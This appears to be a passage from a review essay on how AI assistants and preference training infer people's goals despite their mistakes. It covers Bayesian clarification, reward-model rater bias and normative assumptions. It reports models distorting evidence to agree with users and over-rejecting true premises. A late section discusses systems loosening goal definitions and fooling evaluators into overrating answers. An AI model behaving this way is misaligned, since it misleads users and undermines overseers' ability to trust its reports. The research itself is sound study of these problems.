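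A fact-checker that ignored the user would pass this test, since the claim is false however firmly the user states it. The models seem to do worse because they respond to the user. Sathyanathan and colleagues examined 240 failures. The models expressed doubt in their reasoning in 57% of them and selected or distorted evidence to support the claim in 43%. The researchers suggest that models treat agreement as what the user wants. If so, the models infer a goal, but they mistake wanting to be right for wanting to be told so. The strongest demands are ambiguous, however, because someone who asks for an article supporting a claim may want just that, perhaps for a debate.

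Assistants can also correct users too readily. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) points out that most real questions rest on true premises, while many benchmarks have a far higher share of false premises than real users' questions do. Methods built for those benchmarks often reject any premise they can't prove, which makes them worse at answering ordinary questions. Suppose 5% of questions contain a false premise, and a checker catches 80% of these but also rejects 10% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 questions, it will correctly reject 40 premises and wrongly reject 95, so about 70% of its corrections will be mistaken. To judge by Bayes' rule whether a premise is false, an assistant needs a realistic estimate of how often people are wrong.

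An assistant also needs to know what the user is doing with a false statement. According to *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026), when a user mentions a false belief, models often check the fact and fail to acknowledge that the user holds the belief. This is a nuisance if the user is taking notes or brainstorming and wants the assistant to keep track of what they think. An instruction can suppress the fact-checking, but it could also suppress useful corrections. An assistant with a good model of the user would correct the belief only when it interferes with the user's goal.

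Language models can change their medical advice in response to how a patient writes. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), rewording patient messages in different styles, with the clinical content unchanged, altered models' treatment advice more than clinicians'. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) describes cases where a rewritten message changed the models' recommendations but not those of most physicians. In one case, a patient with stomach pain writes in an uncertain tone, and models recommend more medical resources than necessary. Style can be legitimate evidence of a behaviour type, since a hesitant patient may be playing down the symptoms. But clinicians mostly kept their decisions when they read the reworded messages, which suggests that the models overreact to style more than they correct for patients' errors.

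When a user chooses the wrong way to reach a goal, the assistant has to set aside what the user asked for, so this kind of mistake comes closest to the problem of inferring intent despite error. The simplest cases are what *ReIn* calls "unsupported" requests, which ask for either an action the service can't perform or an option it doesn't offer. *ReIn* assumes that the user doesn't know the exact limits of the service. An assistant can detect both types of request by checking its list of tools, but it needs some idea of the user's goal to suggest an alternative.

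The XY problem is harder because the user's chosen method exists but is a bad one. Even here, the assistant can often rely on what most users want. Nearly everyone who wants to parse XML with regular expressions is trying to get data out of a file, so recommending a parser will usually be right whoever is asking. To test whether an assistant models the user's error, researchers could send it the same question from two users, one whose earlier messages show that they don't know what a parser is, and another whose messages show that they know parsers well but have a damaged file that parsers reject. An assistant that recommends a parser to both is relying on what people usually want and hasn't inferred whether each user is making a mistake.

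Self-contradictory requests, like the one in the sorting example, would be an even cleaner test, because researchers could control how often each simulated user had misused a term before. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on language models.

### When to ask

An assistant that is unsure what the user meant can ask. Suppose a wrong answer costs the user five times as much time as a question does, and that a question always settles the matter. If the assistant's best guess is right with probability *p*, it should ask whenever

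$$5 \times (1 - p) > 1, \quad \text{that is, whenever } p < 0.8$$

Whether the assistant should act or ask for clarification therefore depends on how reliable it thinks the user is. In the sorting example, it should act on a bare "descending" from a stranger (*p* = 0.84), but ask for clarification if the user has already shown confusion (*p* = 0.56). An assistant that assumes everyone chooses their words carefully won't ask often enough.

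Current models differ in when they ask for more information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) gave three models incomplete medical cases in which they could make a diagnosis, ask for more information or leave the decision to someone else. Depending on the pair compared, two models chose different actions in 33.5% to 61.5% of cases. At least two of the three must therefore have been using a poor rule, unless the options were so close in value that the choice hardly mattered.

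In 105 cases from the same study where the Qwen model had asked for information, the researchers gave it either that information or randomly chosen facts about the patient. The model made a diagnosis in 68% of cases with the requested information, compared with 57% with random facts. It made a correct diagnosis in 44% of all cases with the requested information and 38% with random facts, a difference that could be due to chance. About two-thirds of the diagnoses it made were correct either way. The answers to its questions seem to have made the model more likely to make a diagnosis without making it clearly more accurate.

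### What developers tell models to assume

Developers also publish guidance on how their models should interpret users. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says the model should read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally and attend to the goal behind a request. For example, someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices without necessarily fixing them. The constitution also says Claude should not assume too much about what users "really" want, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly says models should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording.

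These documents make it harder to tell where an assistant's behaviour comes from. If Claude looks past a user's mistaken wording, it may be drawing on what it learned about human error in pretraining, or it may have learned in post-training to look for an underlying goal in every request. Comparing the same model before and after post-training could help to separate these explanations. However, an instruction to look for the underlying goal doesn't include how often people misuse "descending", or which people do, so a model that gets this right must have learned it from examples.

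## Learning preferences without an explicit model of rationality

If developers misjudge how reliable people's choices are when training a system on them, the error can affect everything the system does, whereas an assistant that misjudges one user may get only one request wrong. The usual remedy is to specify a model of human rationality and use it to infer preferences from choices, but people err in too many ways for anyone to have specified a complete model. If language models have already learned from text how people err, developers could perhaps infer preferences without specifying such a model themselves.

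### Why behaviour can't separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the assumptions about error have to come from somewhere other than behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which gives the value of each outcome to that person, and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and reflects the person's skill, haste and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*).

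Now define an anti-planner, −*p*, which does with any reward function what *p* would do with its opposite. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

A woman who drinks tea every morning may like tea and choose what she likes, or she may hate tea and reliably choose what she hates. The two accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her for longer doesn't help. Other accounts also fit, such as one in which she wants nothing and follows a fixed script. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner (a rule for turning rewards into actions) would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

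An AI that acts on the wrong account of a person's preferences could do great harm. Whatever the AI does, at least one reward function that fits the evidence would make its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, doesn't help either. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Two minus signs turn a program for the tea lover into one for the tea hater, so the two are about equally long. The script is among the shortest explanations, because any program for this woman has to produce her behaviour, and the script needs almost nothing else.

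They also argue that the sensible account is longer than these odd ones because it has to specify the size of every bias. For instance, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This claim about length is a conjecture, and one can doubt it because human behaviour is so complicated that the shortest program for it might well use real goals and real biases. But even then, the program with the two extra minus signs would be only slightly longer.

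People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These beliefs enter Bayes' rule through both the prior and the likelihood.

The proof concerns inferring people's goals, not predicting their behavior, so a language model could in principle predict everything people do and write without distinguishing their mistakes from their preferences.

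### Kasparov's weak move

The computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned whether the proof matters in practice, since it would be ridiculous to suppose that Garry Kasparov was trying to lose when he won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong and Gorman (2023), in *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*, agree about Kasparov. But Armstrong has tried to lose to his young daughter and failed, because she didn't see the opportunity he had left her. To tell such cases apart, observers need to know the context and what it means to people.

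Armstrong and Gorman propose that language models can supply this knowledge, since they are trained on many descriptions of what people do and why. They told GPT-3 that Kasparov, playing Deep Blue for $700,000, had moved his queen to d3 when d4 would have been better, and asked whether he really wanted to win. GPT-3's answer was that he definitely did. When they described the same move in a game against his young daughter, whom he was trying to encourage to play, its answer was that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game than about winning.

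Suppose a grandmaster makes such a move 10% of the time when he wants to win and 60% of the time when he wants to let his opponent win. If he is playing Deep Blue, an observer who starts out 99.9% sure that he wants to win should still be 99.4% sure after the move. If he is playing his daughter, an observer who starts out 30% sure should drop to 7%. These rates are the same in both games, so the difference comes from the prior. GPT-3's answers therefore show that it had learned what people usually want in each situation, but they provide little evidence about whether it had learned how people err. The second prompt also nearly stated the goal.

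Using a language model doesn't remove the need for an assumption, either. Writing is also behaviour, and someone who systematically wrote the opposite of what they meant would write "I want to win" when they wanted to lose. A developer who trusts the model's answer assumes that people mostly describe their goals correctly. This assumption seems reasonable, but it is still normative, and Armstrong and Gorman accept that the proof holds.

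One reader of their post argued that text seldom links an action to its true goal, because goals are hard to put into words. The reader suggested having the model predict behaviour from goals, then inverting those predictions to infer goals from behaviour. Gelpí and colleagues later did much the same in their restaurant experiment, with far better results than asking GPT-4o directly. Another reader tried the Kasparov prompts on the original GPT-3 and got creative but unhelpful answers, while a version trained on human feedback answered sensibly. The original model may have contained the relevant knowledge but not treated the prompt as a question to answer. However, if developers need human feedback to draw out a model's normative assumptions, they also need a way to interpret that feedback.

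### The rationality model inside preference training

Developers usually interpret feedback with the noisy-rational rule, so ordinary preference training does contain a rationality model, even if nobody involved thinks of it as one. For two options, statisticians call the rule the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If *r* is the reward, or score, of an answer, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

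$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Direct preference optimization is a popular method that trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and it uses the same formula. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) point out in *BA-DPO* that the formula treats every comparison as a noisy but unbiased measurement of quality.

The formula uses only the product of β and the reward gap, so it predicts that raters will choose the better answer 73% of the time both when the gap is 1 and β = 1 and when the gap is 2 and β = 0.5. We therefore can't tell from the votes whether raters are careful and have a mild preference or are careless and have a strong one.

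This matters when some questions are harder to judge than others. For example, raters might pick the safer of two medical answers 73% of the time, because the difference is technical, and the funnier of two jokes 95% of the time. With β fixed at 1, the reward model learns a reward gap of about 1 for the medical answers and about 3 for the jokes. It therefore weights humour three times as heavily as medical safety, although the raters may only have found the jokes easier to compare.

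Systematic bias causes a different problem. If raters favour long answers for no good reason, their bias adds to the reward gap. For two equally good answers, a bias of 1 towards the longer one makes raters choose it 73% of the time, and the reward model learns to score it 1 higher. Collecting more votes makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

Averaging across raters weakens a bias that only a few of them have, but doesn't remove it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about distressed raters. For example, if one rater in ten has a bias of 1 toward longer answers and the rest have none, raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 52% of the time on average, and the reward model learns a bonus of about 0.09 for length, however many raters take part.

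Training can then amplify the bias. Ferrara and colleagues signed pairs of answers with first names that suggested a gender and a race, and simulated 60 raters who on average favoured certain names. A rater with the average bias would choose the answer with the favoured name about 73% of the time when both answers were equally good. The assistant used favoured names half the time before training and 96% of the time afterwards.

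They also prove a small-scale version of Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Votes can show how raters' biases differ, but not how large the biases are overall. The table shows three explanations for the votes of two raters, one with a bias of 1.5 towards long answers and the other with a bias of 0.5.

| True value of length | First rater's bias | Second rater's bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
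| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

All three rows predict the same votes, though both raters overvalue length in the first row and undervalue it in the last. Ferrara and colleagues say that choosing between such explanations is a normative decision and that the labels don't determine it.

### Explicit, learned and implicit models of error

Developers can model a person's bias explicitly instead of treating the person as merely noisy. Chan and colleagues found in simulations that even an inexact model of the bias can help. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of irrationality but had the wrong value for its strength inferred rewards much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness was better than ignoring short-sightedness. The two forms were giving less weight to the future and ignoring everything beyond a fixed number of steps.

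*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites two less encouraging theoretical results. The first is that an incorrect model of behaviour almost always leads to incorrect reward functions. The second is that when actions vary continuously, as in steering a car, a tiny error in the model can cause a huge error in the inferred reward. These proofs describe possible failures, and Chan and colleagues measured actual failures in a few simulated worlds, so approximate models may often work without being safe to rely on.

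Ferrara and colleagues' method explicitly models rater bias during preference training. The developer names an attribute, such as length, and the training procedure estimates how much each rater favours it. Votes that match a rater's bias then have less influence on the assistant, and votes that go against it have more. The method removed 81 to 95% of the shift in the signature experiment. On a public dataset with 227 real raters, it removed about half of the increase in response length that ordinary training causes, with no loss in judged quality.

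The developer has to know which attributes to name. When the signatures carried two biased attributes and the researchers named only one, the method only partly corrected that one and left the other in place. The method also requires choosing between explanations like those in the table. By default, it assumes the model used the attribute at the right rate before preference training.

Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the behaviour itself. The training data are examples of behaviour for which the reward is known. The network condenses a few examples of someone's behaviour into a short code for what they want, then uses the code to predict the reward in any situation. This is close to amortized inference, except that the training cases need not come from a simulator. With enough training examples, the network approaches the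 best possible inference for the kind of behaviour it was trained on. It performed well on simulated robot-arm tasks even when the demonstrations were poor.

However, researchers know the reward only if someone assigns or judges it. They can ask people to move a block to a certain spot and record their fumbling attempts, but they can't assign someone a wish to quit smoking and record a genuine relapse. The method also requires the people it is used on to behave like the people it was trained on, so a network trained on clumsy but patient people may misread hurried ones.

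Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, focus on raters who are misinformed. In a well-known early experiment, an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The hand sometimes only hovered between the ball and the camera, and raters who thought it had grasped the ball approved. A developer who knew what the raters believed could count the approval as a vote for grasping instead of for hovering. In their theory, a rater's score for an observation *o*, such as a video, is

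$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{\text{features}} (\text{how strongly the rater believes the feature is present}) \times (\text{its value to the rater})$$

If the developer knows the raters' beliefs and scores, their values are often the only unknowns left. But if raters believe the hand is holding the ball steadily in every video where they believe it has grasped the ball, the developer can learn only the combined value of the two features from the scores. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to estimate what raters believe, but haven't tested this. Their theory also assumes that raters judge correctly given their beliefs, so it covers errors caused by misinformation but not by bias.

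Relying on the pretrained model for everything would take the least work. Developers already do this to some extent, because a reward model usually starts as a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined what reward models keep from that starting point. The study had ten leading reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Google's Gemma models favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while those built on Meta's Llama models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom.

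To find the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both starting points with identical data and settings. The difference shrank during training but levelled off about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after that many. An existing pair of reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve abilities of the original model.

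These results show that pretraining affects how a reward model generalises from the same human judgements. They don't directly show that reward models inherit assumptions about human error, because a preference for "love" over "freedom" isn't a theory of how people make mistakes. If model families interpret human behaviour differently, relying on the pretrained model for that interpretation will give results that depend on the model chosen.

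| Approach | Where the assumptions about error come from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit bias model (Chan and colleagues, Ferrara and colleagues) | The developer | Misses biases that nobody listed |
| Learned map from behaviour to reward (Schwarzer and colleagues) | Labelled examples | Needs known rewards and familiar behaviour |
| Model of raters' beliefs (Lang and Forré) | Estimates of what raters think they saw | Doesn't cover bias, and is untested |
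| Pretrained model (Armstrong and Gorman) | Text | Assumptions are hidden and vary between models |

### Do models know about biases, and do they use what they know?

Armstrong and Gorman's proposal requires text to contain the right assumptions, and it seems to for textbook biases. In experiments by Horter and colleagues, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking identified the more biased of two answers 98% of the time on questions about eight well-known biases. One example is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active woman and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

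A much smaller model, Mistral-7B, was right 82% of the time on a collection of 29 biases, but this was after the researchers had used 20 labelled examples per bias to find where its judgements were systematically backwards, and reversed them. For some biases, then, the model could tell the answers apart but labelled the wrong one as the mistake. Developers can correct this only if they already know the right answer.

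Text also contains many conflicting assumptions about behaviour and rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People within one culture disagree too. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people what the rational choice was in a famous puzzle about gambles. Participants gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A language model trained on such text would learn several standards of rationality, and a prompt could bring out any of them.

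Even if a model has the right assumptions, it may not apply them to the people it learns from. The experiment by Horter and colleagues gives unusually direct evidence of this, though they designed it for another purpose. They built a reward model from the base version of Mistral-7B, trained it on their mostly biased simulated judgements and used it to train an assistant. With β held constant, the assistant gave the unbiased answer only about 1.7% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training. The instruction-tuned version of the same model could recognise most of these biases when asked, but ordinary preference training did not lead the reward model to discount the biased judgements.

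That isn't surprising, since the training procedure rewards a close fit to the judgements. To make use of the model's knowledge, Horter and colleagues had to ask for it and put the answer into the formula. If *D* is the estimated probability that a judgement reflects a bias, they set

$$\beta = \text{logistic}\bigl(k\,(\theta - D)\bigr)$$

where θ is the level of suspicion at which a judgement loses half its weight and *k* controls how sharply the weight falls. The assistant then gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time. This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing Armstrong and Gorman's idea in preference training, and the language model's knowledge helped only as part of an explicit rationality model.

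The improvement depended on how well the language model identified each bias. For the 21 biases that it identified with over 85% accuracy, the assistant improved by more than 80 percentage points over training with constant β. For the four that it identified less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most one point. Training with a low β also discards most of the information in a biased judgement, because the judgement is treated as nearly random. An observer who knew the direction of the bias could still learn from it.

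Real users are harder to interpret than these simulated judgements. Language models often overestimate how rational people will be when choosing between gambles, and research on what models represent about users has mostly found demographics and attitudes. An assistant may be able to identify the sunk-cost fallacy when asked about it, but still take the request at face value when a user wants help rescuing a failing project.

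### What optimisation does to the assumptions

A reward model that predicts people's preferences correctly on ordinary answers may fail on the answers an assistant produces after training. Training favors whatever scores highest, so it tends to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) shows that fixing one bias can make another worse. A small Llama model trained with a penalty on long answers gave shorter answers, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The same training without the penalty barely changed the model's confidence or accuracy. When longer answers no longer receive higher rewards, training can reinforce other features that raters associate with good answers, such as a confident tone.

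Such a shift is easy to miss. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score measured on a fixed set of test answers can show whether a bias has gone or only moved, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. To tell the difference, developers have to examine the newly trained assistant's own answers and check features other than the one they set out to fix. The researchers reviewed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias.

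Corrections can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics, where an answer can be longer without being less correct. An older model scored wordy answers higher, while leading newer ones sometimes scored them lower.

Normative assumptions learned from text would face the same pressure. Armstrong and Gorman warn that a system may understand "human flourishing" well in text but still mean something different by it than people do. In the discussion of the post, one participant argued that a system with goals stated in words has an incentive to loosen the definitions, because a looser definition of flourishing is easier to meet. Another replied that this can happen only if the system that pursues the goal also controls the one that interprets it. If the two are kept separate, the first could still learn to fool the second. Assistants have already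 learned to fool people in a similar way. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study in which language models led evaluators who were short of time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs.

### When people dispute what counts as a mistake

The Linda problem has a right answer, but many choices that psychologists call biased don't. A woman turns down a coin toss that would win her 150 dollars or lose her 100. On average she would gain 25 dollars. If losses count double for her, the toss is worth

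$$0.5 \times 150 - 0.5 \times 2 \times 100 = -25$$

and she is right to decline. She may really feel a loss twice as much as an equal gain, in which case the double weight is part of what she wants. Or she may expect a loss to hurt much more than it would, in which case it is a mistake. Both accounts predict the same choice for every gamble of this kind. They are far more plausible than the woman who hates tea and always drinks it, and they lead to different advice about her savings.

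Asking her more questions could provide some evidence. If someone offered her a hundred such tosses and told her only the total, her chance of losing money overall would be about 2%. She might accept, which would suggest that she had exaggerated the importance of a single loss. But if she had to watch each toss, she would see about 50 losses, and if she truly hates losing, she might sensibly refuse. We can't tell from her choices which situation reveals her real preference.

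Asking her to think it over doesn't fully settle the matter either. Slovic and Tversky's participants changed their views of what was rational after hearing an argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. An assistant that explained the odds and then asked again would learn something useful, but the way it explained them might influence her answer.

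When someone procrastinates, it is unclear which of her choices should count. On Monday, a student asks an assistant to block video sites until she has finished an essay. On Thursday, with the essay half done, she asks it to unblock them. A hyperbolic discounter would do this, and an assistant that trusted her Monday request would refuse. But she may have made Monday's plan because she thought a good student should, and then sensibly decided on Thursday that she needs an evening off.

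When someone regrets a choice, a language model may treat either the choice or the regret as what the person really wanted, without anyone noticing. People probably write more about regretting a wasted evening than about enjoying one, so a model that learned its assumptions from text might give the regret too much weight. In an explicit model, a critic can at least find the line that counts impatience as an error and object to it.

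Explicit models have so far mostly assumed that patterns such as loss aversion are mistakes. Chan and colleagues simulate loss aversion as a distortion of the person's true reward, which makes it a mistake by definition in their experiments. Horter and colleagues describe loss aversion and hyperbolic discounting as ways people's stated preferences can depart from what they would want on reflection. They acknowledge the risk of paternalism but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational. This is a good defence for the Linda problem, but the experiments on loss aversion show only what people choose. Whether those choices are irrational depends on the standard of rationality, which is in dispute.

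An assistant can leave both explanations open and choose an action that is acceptable under either, such as unblocking the sites for an hour and asking the student whether her plan has changed. This is harder when the assistant must make one irreversible decision, or when a developer has to give each answer a single score.

### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the search for true preferences behind people's mistakes is often misguided. People construct many of their preferences when they have to choose, by weighing reasons and values that may have no common scale. Someone torn between a career abroad and caring for a parent may have no hidden number for each option, in which case an observer has nothing to recover. Preferences also change over time and with context. They accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value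 off against another. For a general-purpose assistant, they propose that the people affected negotiate and agree on standards that suit its social role.

A role can settle some questions that behaviour leaves open. A financial adviser's job is to explain the odds, check that the client has understood them and then respect the client's decision, so the adviser doesn't have to decide whether loss aversion is a mistake. An assistant could follow the same rule with the woman who declined the coin toss. The rule still involves a normative assumption, but one that people can read and argue about.

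However, role standards don't remove the need to infer what people want, because a good assistant has to understand requests. For example, a user who asks for "descending" order with the oldest on top has an ordinary preference that someone could simply ask about. Much of what assistants do is understand requests like this one.

The people who negotiate the standards can also be misinformed, short-sighted or swayed by the order of the questions. Whoever turns their answers into rules must decide which answers to take at face value. This is the original problem again, although here people can challenge the decision. The adviser's rule also depends on a judgement about error, because an adviser needs to know how people tend to misunderstand the odds to check that a client has understood them.
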